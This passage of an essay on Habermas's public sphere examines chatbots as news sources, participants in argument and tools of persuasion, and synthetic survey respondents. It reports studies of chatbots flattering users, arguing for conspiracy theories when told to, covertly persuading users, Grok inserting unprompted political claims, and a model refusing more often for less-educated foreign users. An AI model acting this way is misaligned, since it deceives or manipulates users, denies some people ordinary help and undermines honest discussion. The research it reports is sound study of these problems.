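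If Bruns is right, the shared topics have held up better than the arguments about them. But in *From the Public Sphere to a Network of Publics* (2026), he calls Habermas's single public sphere "irretrievably fractured" into many online and offline spaces, which overlap, often by chance, and do many of the same jobs. He adds that researchers have studied these spaces separately and still have no model of how they connect. Those connections determine whether a topic gets from one space to the rest, so his account has the same gap as Habermas's.

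One way to fill the gap is to measure how much audiences overlap. Suppose 40 per cent of a country uses one news outlet and 20 per cent uses another. If people chose at random, 8 per cent would use both. A much smaller overlap would suggest that the two audiences avoid each other's outlet. Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen (2017) used this kind of method to study print, television and online audiences in six countries. They found surprisingly high overlap, and online audiences were no more fragmented than offline ones. Fletcher, Nielsen and Craig Robertson later estimated that, in most of the seven countries they studied, around 5 per cent of online news users or fewer relied only on partisan online sources whose audience shared their politics. In the United States, the figure was more than 10 per cent. Daniel Muise and colleagues (2022) tracked what Americans watched on television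 and visited online, and found that about 17 per cent had a partisan diet of television news, compared with about 4 per cent online.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Facebook's own data. Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues (2023) analysed the political news available to 208 million American adults during the 2020 election, as part of the same collaboration with Meta that produced the chronological-feed experiment. Liberals and conservatives differed in the news their friends, pages and groups posted, more in what the feed showed them, and most in what they clicked or shared. One part of the news on Facebook had an almost entirely conservative audience and contained most of the stories that fact-checkers had rated false.

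Both sets of findings can be true because the studies measured different things. González-Bailón and colleagues found more segregation when they compared individual stories than when they compared whole outlets. A newspaper's readers all received the same front page, even if some skipped it. On a feed, two people can get news from the same paper while one sees only its stories about crime and the other only its stories about rents. Audience overlap was a good measure of shared topics when people bought whole newspapers, but it overstates how much people share when software selects stories individually.

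Researchers seldom measure the topics themselves. Habermas's condition concerns which issues people think need deciding, and the best experimental evidence on that comes from Gauthier and colleagues. They found that switching to X's ranked feed modestly changed which issues users thought a government should deal with first. Those users hadn't withdrawn from politics, but their priorities came to differ from other users', which is the kind of divergence the condition is meant to prevent.

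People who see hardly any news may be a bigger problem for shared attention than people in echo chambers, and studies of partisan audiences mostly leave them out. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, 40 per cent of respondents said they sometimes or often avoided the news. The evidence supports a weaker claim than Habermas's picture of sealed circles. Most people's sources overlap, and the minority whose sources don't is larger in the United States than in most of Europe. Susen (2023), in *A New Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere*, also warns against overstating the change, because people keep their capacity for criticism. They can use that capacity to judge what they see, but not subjects that never reach them.

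### News from chatbots

A newspaper editor chooses which matters readers hear about, whereas chatbot users mostly choose for themselves by asking questions. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 per cent of people used a chatbot for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. The share was 17 per cent among the youngest adults and 5 per cent among the oldest. Only 1 per cent of people called AI their main source of news. Growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reports that use was not rising in Britain or the United States.

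Chatbots currently depend on topics that other media have already made public. Among people who used them for news, the most common use was asking follow-up questions (42 per cent), which people can only do if they have already heard about the story. About a third used them to get the latest news, to summarise it or to judge whether a source was reliable. The most intensive news consumers were also more likely to use chatbots for news, at 18 per cent against 7 per cent of those who look at the news once a day. People on the far left and far right used them for news more than others, probably because they tend to be more interested in politics.

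Publishers fear that readers will take the chatbot's answer and never visit the article. The Reuters Institute found that 4 per cent of all respondents across 27 markets click through from chatbots to original sources, which is roughly two in five of those who use chatbots for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that "only 4 percent regularly click through to original sources" directly after a figure for active users, so it is easy to misread the 4 per cent as a share of those users. People don't report their own clicking very reliably, but the true share of chatbot news users who click through is probably far above 4 per cent. Chatbot users were also more likely than search or social media users to say that they clicked to verify the news.

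More people read AI-written news than ask for it. Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that, across nine countries, an average of 20 per cent of respondents had seen a bullet-point AI news summary in the past week. Someone who reads such a summary above an article hasn't chosen to use a chatbot.

### Testing the answers

Citizens who ask chatbots about the same event still need answers that describe the same event. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested this with the BBC in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions drawn from ones audiences had asked. They did so in 14 languages, and each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.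 Journalists from the broadcasters then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialising and context.

Of the answers, 45 per cent had at least one significant issue, meaning one that EBU and BBC researchers thought could materially mislead the user. Counting smaller problems, the figure was 81 per cent. Sourcing was the most common significant failing, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and missing context at 14 per cent. Gemini had significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, against 30 to 37 per cent for the others, almost entirely because 72 per cent of its answers had significant sourcing problems. The four chatbots had similar rates of significant accuracy problems, between 18 and 22 per cent.

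Some of the errors would have left users with out-of-date information. Three assistants named Francis as pope after he had died and Leo XIV had been elected, and one of these answers also gave the date of Francis's death. Asked who had won Portugal's elections, Copilot gave the results from 2024, although the country had held another election a month before the question. Nearly half the answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had significant problems, not counting problems with sourcing. Two neighbours who asked such questions on the same evening could get different answers about who was pope or who had won an election, and nothing would show them that their answers differed. Readers of an out-of-date newspaper could at least see the date at the top of the page.

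The 45 per cent figure should be read with caution. The journalists were judging, among other things, how well companies that compete with their employers for readers had used those employers' work. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many news articles or pub conversations would have passed the same five tests. The broadcasters were also campaigning for tighter rules on these companies. But many of the errors they published, such as the one about the dead pope, are not matters of judgement.

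The assistants had also improved. In the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent in the 2025 round. This may understate the progress, because the first round used paid or business versions of three of the four assistants and the second used only free versions. However, the rounds covered only 362 and 237 answers and differed slightly in method. Companies have since replaced all of these models.

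No later round has replaced the 2025 results. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. But when it pressed for enforceable rules at a United Nations event in Geneva in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45 per cent figure from 2025.

In August 2026 the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, ran a harder test, putting 30 questions based on Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines. In one example, described by Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv. Russia had shelled it in June, and accounts aligned with the Kremlin had blamed Ukraine. Huo (2026), in *AI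 chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly rejected such false premises and did so better than the search engines, while the AI summaries at the top of search results did worse. The chatbots' results are encouraging for the condition of shared topics, because Habermas feared losing any common way to identify false news.

The same month, *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) summarised three studies in which chatbots could get their facts right but still lend some credibility to conspiracy theories by failing on context and judgement. A chatbot might correctly report that a theory exists and who believes it without making clear that it is baseless.

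### Different answers and identical ones

Chatbots could damage the common discussion in two opposite ways. They might give each person a different account of the same question, so that citizens no longer attend to the same matter, or they might give everyone the same account, so that citizens attend to the same matter but all hold the same opinion about it. The Decoder mentions the first danger, along with the hope that chatbots may show people a wider range of perspectives than they would otherwise find.

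Researchers have found that chatbots' answers differ between languages. Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues (2024) asked three chatbots about Russian disinformation on the war in Ukraine, in English, Russian and Ukrainian. Accuracy varied with the chatbot and the language, and the same chatbot could answer differently when asked an identical question again. Aleksandra Urman and Makhortykh found that Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, usually declined to answer Russian-language questions about Vladimir Putin, even when the information was easy to find through Google's search engine. Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2024) had a range of models describe political figures from recent history and found that the same model's assessments could differ between Chinese and English.

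Division by language isn't quite what Habermas feared, since people who read different languages have rarely read the same newspapers. It is more serious in countries such as Ukraine or Belgium, where citizens who speak different languages elect the same parliament.

Differences in how chatbots answer different users are closer to Habermas's fear. Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) attached short invented biographies to factual questions. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11 per cent of the questions when the biography described a less educated foreigner with poor English, against 3.6 per cent when there was no biography. Ethan Perez and colleagues (2022) found that models tended to repeat a user's political views back to them when a biography revealed those views. Present chatbots remember much more about their users than those models could, and newer training may have reduced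 the tendency, so these results show that the effect is possible but not how large it is today.

The evidence for sameness is at least as strong, and it covers more models. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked ten leading models to write about 212 political issues, using about 2.5 million prompts based on real user requests. The models often leaned to one side of an issue, and usually to the same side. On the issues compared with American polls, all the models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones. Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern outside politics. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers compared time to a river or a weaver.

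The evidence suggests that chatbots give users similar, averaged answers more than a different account for each person, though language makes a real difference and nobody has measured the effect of long-term personalisation well. Feeds seem to show different people different stories. Similar answers from chatbots wouldn't break the condition of shared topics, and might even help to meet it. They would bring back the single, authoritative public opinion that Mona Ozouf found in Revolutionary France. But Necker's readers knew that the *Compte rendu* was his own view and that he had enemies, whereas people who ask different companies' chatbots the same question may take matching answers for independent confirmation, even though the models have learned from much the same text.

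Even if a chatbot gave everyone the same answer to the same question, its users could come to ask about different subjects. One person asks about the cardinal and the necklace, another about the price of bread, and each gets an even-handed summary. Neither learns what the other asked, whereas a newspaper printed both stories on the same sheet. The surveys cover what people do with chatbots, such as asking follow-up questions, but not which subjects they ask about. Outside researchers would need the chatbot companies' records of those questions to find out whether users still ask about the same subjects.

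## Whether a chatbot can take part in an argument

In one respect, chatbots come closer to Habermas's condition that speakers be answerable than much of what the eighteenth-century public read. Someone who uses a chatbot can ask for the evidence behind any sentence, object to it and get a reply within seconds, while a Parisian who read an anonymous libel about Madame du Barry could not question its author. But Habermas also required that people be able to hold the speaker to a claim afterwards.

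### A tax on land

Suppose a government proposes to replace its tax on houses with a yearly tax on the value of the land under them. A retired teacher with a small house and a large garden asks a chatbot about the plan. According to the reply, landlords could not pass the tax on to their tenants, and the tax would be fair because land gets most of its value from nearby schools and railways and little from its owner. When she asks whether the chatbot really supports the plan, the reply is that it does, because it cares about families who cannot afford a home. The replies contain, at least in form, all three of Habermas's validity claims: truth, rightness and sincerity.

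She can dispute the truth of the statement about landlords by answering that her nephew's landlord passes on every cost he can. The chatbot can then explain that rents depend on what tenants can pay and how many homes there are, and that a tax does not make land scarcer. If it can search the web, it can link to studies. Few of her neighbours could defend the statement as well.

Suppose she reads the bill and finds a clause that lets landlords add the tax to existing rents. The chatbot will probably concede the point at once, but someone else who asks that evening may get the original statement without the correction. An economist who lost the same exchange at a public meeting could hardly repeat the statement there a week later, because people would remember. The chatbot may defend the claim as well as the economist does, but nobody can hold it to the outcome of the argument.

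Any blame falls on the company that runs the chatbot. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ruled on the case of a passenger who had relied on Air Canada's chatbot, which wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. The passenger, however, could point to a false statement about a fare and a financial loss, while a teacher who changed her mind about a tax because of a chatbot's bad argument would have no loss to show a court.

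The claim that the tax is fair raises a different problem. She may object that she bought her house under other rules and that her pension does not rise with the price of land. The chatbot can give a sensible answer, perhaps that the state could collect the tax when she sells. But she can also ask what standing it has to tell her what is fair. A neighbour who recommends the tax will pay it or benefit from it, and will go on living near her either way. A chatbot can pass on what other people have found fair, and she can weigh their reasons, but it is not bound by the rules it recommends.

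The teacher has the least evidence when she judges the chatbot's sincerity. The man with the willow could judge whether his neighbour had meant what she said by what she did after he cut the tree. The chatbot does nothing about housing outside the conversation, so the teacher has no conduct to compare with its words. She would have read the same sentence about families if the company had instructed the chatbot to favour the tax.

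### Linguistic machines

Philosophers disagree about whether these gaps put chatbots outside the argument altogether. Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, thinks they do. He relies on Habermas's concept of the lifeworld, the background of shared experience, relationships and assumptions that people draw on whenever they talk. A claim to truth refers to the world the speakers live in, a claim to rightness to their social relations, and a claim to sincerity to the speaker's inner life. Monti thinks a chatbot has none of these to refer to, so its claims derive from those that people made in its training texts.

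Monti also argues that a chatbot cannot challenge the rules it follows when it speaks. If developers ban a word, the chatbot cannot argue against the ban and get it revised, as a person could try to do. Habermas requires the parties to an argument to recognise one another as people who can take responsibility for their actions. Monti concludes that chatbots are not communicative agents. He calls them "linguistic machines", and thinks fluent speech has never before existed without this kind of agency.

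The argument from missing experience is weaker than it seems. The economist at the public meeting has never lived under a land tax either. She knows its effects from studies, and most citizens know most public matters from reading. A chatbot that looks up the bill can also check a statement against a source outside its training data. Monti's point about rules is harder to answer, because it holds however the chatbot works internally. A company can change what its chatbot will argue from one day to the next without giving users a reason.

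Monti denies that chatbots are speakers, but he adds that people still form opinions while talking to them and pick up words for what they value. Whether the teacher comes to think of the plan as a "garden tax" or as "the community's share" may settle what she thinks of it. Monti borrows the term "value capture" from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who uses it for cases where an institution's ready-made version of a value takes over someone's own reasoning. Monti would call it domination if companies or governments could choose such words for millions of people without having to justify the choice. He presents this as a risk. The research he cites suggests that the values in chatbots' answers currently shift erratically with language and context, though developers and expert users can steer them.

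Habermas argued in 1981 that markets and bureaucracies "colonise" the lifeworld when money and administrative orders replace talk, for example in families and schools. In *ChatGPT, a colonialist agent of lifeworlds*, Martineau, Berlinski and Rowe (2026) argue that chatbots are doing this to conversation itself. In their view, people can deal with a chatbot only instrumentally, as with a tool, because it strings together probable sentences without understanding them, and because its assertions change too much over time for it to count as sincere. They call chatbots "imperialist agents", since people use them for more and more activities, and "derealization agents", since they give the illusion of a real exchange. They want to confine chatbots to clearly defined instrumental uses.

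The teacher's case suggests that the changing assertions are a real obstacle. The larger thesis is about quantity, though, and supporting it requires evidence that people now ask a chatbot when they would otherwise have argued with one another. The teacher might otherwise have asked nobody. Political talk also appears to be a small part of how people use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. According to Anthropic, about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues, and about 0.5 per cent concerned elections or voting.

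Other writers give qualified answers. *Stop saying LLM* (2025) rejects the term "stochastic parrots", which Martineau and colleagues use for these systems, because the training texts record socially formed discourse and not just surface patterns. But it recommends precaution and proposes "polis tests", in which particular communities would publicly evaluate such systems and judge their place in public debate. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) treats some chatbots as borderline cases that produce "proto-assertions". This fits the land tax exchange, in which the chatbot could state and defend a claim but not stand by it. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2022) argues that the right norms depend on the kind of discussion, and treats scientific, democratic and creative discussion separately. For example, an invented tax rate would be harmless in a short story but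 a serious error in advice to a voter.

### Good reasons from anyone

Habermas's condition that participants disregard status is a reason not to exclude chatbots. A sound explanation of why landlords cannot pass on a land tax is equally sound whether it comes from a professor, a tenant or a machine. Dismissing it because a chatbot produced it is like refusing to listen to a watchmaker's son in a salon because of his birth.

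The best-known evidence that people respond to a machine's reasons is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). In the study, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed in and their evidence for it, then rated their belief from 0 to 100. Some then had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model current at the time, which the researchers had instructed to refute the evidence they had given. The others talked to it about something unrelated. The conversations lasted 8.4 minutes on average, and participants knew they were talking to an AI.

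Belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first group than in the second, and by 12.3 points more when the researchers repeated the experiment. Among people recontacted two months after the first experiment, belief had not risen again. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of the model's claims as true and none as false. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues corrected their data, which reduced the number of believers in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044 but left the overall fall in belief at about 20 per cent.

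In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) tested whether people gave way because they think of a machine as neutral. They introduced the same kind of chatbot to some of their 955 participants as an AI and to others as an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and belief in other poorly supported ideas by about 5, and the label made no significant difference. Leaving out the 21 per cent of the "expert" group who suspected an AI did not change the result.

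Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite looking like AI, not because of it. But people care about the speaker when they suspect a motive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT defend economists' consensus view to people who held a misconception. It changed fewer minds when people had heard that it was politically biased, which seems a sensible reaction from those who cannot check every claim. Overall, these experiments support Habermas's assumption that citizens can change their minds for reasons, even about beliefs that psychologists had considered almost immune to evidence.

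### More claims, fewer true ones

People also change their minds for bad reasons. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans, across four experiments, to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They then told a chatbot to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. With the standard version of GPT-4o, arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.9 points and arguing for it raised belief by 11.9. The two effects did not differ significantly in size, although nearly all the theories were false.

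When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, the increase shrank to about 4.6 points and the decrease stayed at about 11. In some conversations the model began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as the accurate facts accumulated. But even the truthful version persuaded some people of falsehoods, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Three of the four newer models in the last experiment generally followed the instruction to promote the theory. GPT-5.2 mostly did not, and argued the opposite in 62.5 per cent of those conversations. This complicates Monti's point that a chatbot cannot resist its instructions, though he could answer that OpenAI's training produced the resistance.

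*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes chatbots persuasive. In three experiments, British adults held more than 91,000 conversations with 19 models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after each conversation. The researchers varied the models' size and training, how much information they had about the person, and the strategy they used, such as telling stories or appealing to moral values.

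Tailoring messages with personal information added less than half a point to their effect on average. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the chatbot was simply told to be as persuasive as possible. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word written message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interactive or tailored messages over a generic one, so the benefit of conversation may depend on how it is conducted.

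Whatever made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. About four fifths of the 466,769 claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked were accurate. But when a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent with other strategies. Telling a model to fabricate evidence did not make it more persuasive. They therefore think the errors are more likely a by-product of producing so many claims than the cause of the persuasion.

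Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) found the same mixture in election campaigns. According to Scientific American, they had Americans rate Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 to 100 and then talk to a chatbot that argued for one of them. Smithsonian magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris and Harris supporters more than two towards Trump. It also reports that chatbots shifted voters' ratings by about ten points in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots that gave facts persuaded people more than those that told good stories, but were also prone to falsehood.

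In a later set of experiments, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI against human experts, including 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments reliably did better than the AI.

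The debaters then spent eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, but the gap narrowed only to 4.1 points. The gap closed when the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length, sent at human speed. Without the limit, the AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but only about 12 under the limit. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's views moved than the number of accurate claims.

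Habermas thought the better argument could win if people set rank and force aside, but in these conversations the side that made more claims tended to win. Participants could hardly have checked 37 claims in 15 minutes, and their sense that the other side had lied had almost nothing to do with how much of what they had read was false. The reasons could still have been good, and the AI may sometimes have had an advantage because it made a thorough case that a tired debater left out. But persuasion is poor evidence of good reasons. An opinion poll taken after such conversations would not show whether people had learned something or had run out of objections.

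When Hackenburg and colleagues returned to the participants five to ten months later, the AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

### Agreement on demand

In most of these experiments the chatbot contradicted people because researchers had told it to. Without such an instruction, chatbots tend to agree with people, which researchers call sycophancy. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. They also found that five leading AI assistants consistently gave sycophantic answers. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the chatbot flatter users excessively.

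In experiments with 3,285 people, Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots that agreed with people's political views with chatbots that challenged them. People preferred the agreeable ones. After a short conversation with one, they held their views more strongly and with more certainty, whereas the challenging chatbots had the opposite effect. They also considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones biased.

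The conspiracy experiments support this only in part. In the first, Costello and colleagues found that people rated a chatbot as more collaborative, and its arguments as stronger, when it argued for a theory they half believed than when it argued against it. People who talked to the chatbot that argued for the theory also came away with more trust in AI. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments, counting only conversations in which the chatbot had argued as instructed, people rated the one that argued against the theory slightly higher. People do not always rate a chatbot lower for contradicting them, so a company whose chatbot disagreed with users would not necessarily lose them.

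Flattery damages an argument differently from false claims. If a chatbot agrees with a teacher arguing about rents as soon as she mentions her nephew's landlord, she wins a point she perhaps should have lost and learns nothing about rents. A chatbot that gives in to every objection fails to answer for its claims, just as one that ignores every objection does.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

People in these experiments had agreed, usually for pay, to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with web search and voice input, recruited American voters, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks. One group used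 the ordinary chatbot. For the second, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the conversation gave a natural opening. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, that would mean a shift of about 1 percentage point compared with 21. The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up the subject. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, 40 per cent of the group never came across it. The rest read a median of 54 words about it per conversation, compared with 212 in the open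 conversation, and people who had more conversations about it did not change their views more.

Velez and colleagues chose a subject on which few Americans have firm opinions, and they expect even smaller effects on more divisive ones. But they restrained the chatbot to avoid suspicion and changed only its instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. The experiment is reassuring about a chatbot that slips politics into conversations about recipes and tax returns, but it is less relevant to the teacher, who raised the subject herself and wanted an answer.

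### Kant's reading public

In his 1784 essay *An Answer to the Question: What Is Enlightenment?*, Immanuel Kant distinguished between public and private uses of reason. People use reason publicly when they address the whole world of readers as scholars, and privately when they reason within an office entrusted to them. A citizen must pay a tax, for example, but may make public use of reason by publishing objections to it as unfair or unwise. A clergyman's sermon is a private use of reason, however many people hear it, because he is teaching what his church appointed him to teach.

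By this definition a chatbot's answer about the land tax is a private use of reason, even if millions of people read similar ones, because it follows the company's instructions. It is also private in the ordinary sense, since only the teacher reads it. The lack of other readers seems to do more harm than the company's instructions. The elite debaters also argued for assigned positions, and the Paris lawyers of the 1770s wrote for a fee. Nobody needed to believe that Linguet was devoted to the count of Morangiès, but he signed his brief, the other side printed a reply, and thousands of people could read both.

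In a private conversation with a chatbot, no third person argues the other side. The teacher has to check all 37 claims alone while the chatbot produces more. In a reading public, people who know about rents, pensions or the drafting of bills share that work, and anyone who finds a mistake can publish it for everyone else. When a chatbot mediates a group discussion, at least several people are present and any of them can object. A machine that poses as a citizen on a forum also has an audience, but it deceives those people about whom they could hold to account.

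If the teacher is convinced that landlords cannot pass on the tax, she can say so in a letter to the local newspaper under her own name. The claim is then hers, and when her neighbours point to the clause in the bill, she will have to defend or withdraw what she wrote. The view that good reasons count whoever gives them is strongest in this case, because someone has examined the reasons and taken responsibility for them.

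There is some evidence that people apply a stricter standard to what they say in public than to what they believe after a private chat. In the last of their experiments, Costello and colleagues asked 1,272 people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after talking to the chatbot, and to estimate how likely they were to share it. When the chatbot had argued against the theory, the share who would publish a post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 had argued for the theory, they raised that share by less than nine points, which could have been chance, although both had raised private belief considerably. The posts were only an exercise, and people may be less careful on a real platform.

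In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant argued that a political plan affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only in secret. Covert persuasion fails this test because it depends on people not knowing about it. Still, participants in the eight-week experiment were slightly more likely than the others to consider the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

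In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and sinus treatments. Many of the replies were public posts on X, and within a day people had compared them and publicised the pattern. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. A subtler change that appeared only in private conversations would be much harder to find, because each user would see only their own answer. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could put the same questions to a chatbot repeatedly and watch for answers that become more political. They could then publish their findings, and the company would have to respond in public.

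## How machines count, simulate and imitate public opinion

Nobody can question the public as a whole, so someone has to report what it thinks. As Baker and Mah showed for France before 1789, the people who speak for the public partly create it. Software now does some of this work. Platforms count reactions to posts, survey companies have language models answer in place of people, and propagandists use the same models to write as citizens who do not exist. Habermas's sixth condition requires an opinion that people have formed themselves and that reaches those in power. In each case, as with the Paris parlement, one can ask what supports the claim to speak for the public and who can contradict it.

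### Likes, shares and trends

Likes on a post don't measure opinion the way a vote does. If 40,000 people like a complaint about rents, they haven't answered a fixed question, and some may have liked a joke in it or the author. The count also leaves out everyone who never saw the post, and X's ranking formula favours showing it to users who are likely to react. People who disagree often have no way to appear in the public count. YouTube, for example, has hidden its tally of dislikes since 2021.

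A small minority also writes most of the posts. Stefan Wojcik and Adam Hughes of the Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active tenth of American adults on Twitter wrote 80 per cent of the tweets. Moreau similarly complained that the pamphlets of 1789 were countless but their authors were easy to count. Twitter explained in 2010 that its list of trending topics favoured subjects people were suddenly discussing more than before, so a grievance that people raised steadily for years might never appear on it.

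A large count of opinions can mislead. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* received more than two million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. George Gallup chose a much smaller sample to resemble the electorate and correctly predicted that Roosevelt would win. A platform that counts whoever takes part is using the magazine's method.

Displayed counts of votes and likes also influence the votes and likes that follow. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) added one fake upvote to randomly chosen new comments on a news-sharing site, which raised their final scores by 25 per cent on average. Other users tended to correct fake downvotes. Bought likes can therefore attract some real ones.

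*The Synthetic Public* (Feofanov, 2026) describes fake likes, rigged online votes and simulated voters as parts of one system that creates a false impression of majority opinion, so that people who disagree stay silent for fear of isolation. The mechanism is plausible, but Feofanov provides no measurements and overstates his argument. He writes that the influence can be nearly total and that no facts will change an audience's mind. These claims are hard to reconcile with the experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories.

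In the 1780s, people judged public opinion partly by sales and crowds. Necker's *Compte rendu*, for example, sold 10,000 copies a week. Sales were a poor measure, since a buyer might despise the book, but each buyer had to pay, and anyone could see the queue outside a bookshop. Liking a post is free, and since June 2024 X has let only a post's author see who liked it. Other readers see only the total and cannot check whether the likes came from real people.

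### Surveys without respondents

A survey company at least tries to choose people who resemble the whole population, but few of them take part. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, only about 0.5 to 2 per cent of Americans will complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Online polls that recruit volunteers are cheaper, but some volunteers give bogus answers. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three ways of screening them out. One of these, matching respondents to voter records, made the results less accurate because it removed valid respondents.

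Pollsters therefore have good reason to seek a substitute, and Gallup's company is among those now investigating simulated respondents. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea, often called silicon sampling, to Argyle and colleagues, who showed that a language model could reproduce broad patterns in American political surveys. A researcher might describe a retired teacher of 68 who owns a house in Ohio, have the model answer a question about a land tax as she would, and repeat this with a thousand other descriptions. For a "digital twin", the researcher gives the model a real person's earlier answers and asks how that person would answer new questions.

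*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites one of the best results, in which twins based on interviews scored 0.83 on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. A score of 1 would mean that a twin predicted a person's answers as well as that person could by taking the survey again later. But a model given only people's demographic details already scored 0.74.

*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) explains why such figures overstate how well the twins perform. If nearly everyone in a town thinks the hospital matters and dislikes litter, a twin that always gives the most common answer will get most of each resident's answers right without being able to tell one resident from another. Researchers usually want to know how people differ, such as who is more likely to vote for a candidate. On that measure, the correlation between the twins and the people they model was only about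 as strong as that between height and intelligence.

*Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) tested how well models reproduce the differences between groups, which account for much of the political interest of surveys. The study gave eleven models eight of each respondent's earlier answers and fifteen facts such as age, income and religion, then compared the models' predictions with the person's actual answers. It used one survey of 1,000 Americans about economic inequality and another of 1,513 about national identity. For comparison, the researchers trained an ordinary statistical model on other respondents' answers to the same questions.

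Even the overall totals were poor. With earlier answers alone, the language models would have had to change between 22 and 51 per cent of their answers to match the human totals, compared with about 2 per cent for the statistical model. Adding the demographic facts improved the typical model by less than one point. In the survey on inequality, the typical model reproduced about 42 per cent of the real differences between groups and missed 55 per cent. The differences it produced were generally too small, about a fifth of their real size.

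It reproduced 76 per cent of the differences in people's circumstances, such as debts and savings, but only 22 per cent of the differences in their attitudes, which make up public opinion. Black respondents were 20 points less likely than White respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a priority for the federal government, but seven of the eleven models put the two groups within five points of each other. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say the government was not responsible for providing an adequate income in retirement, but seven models showed atheists as more likely to say so.

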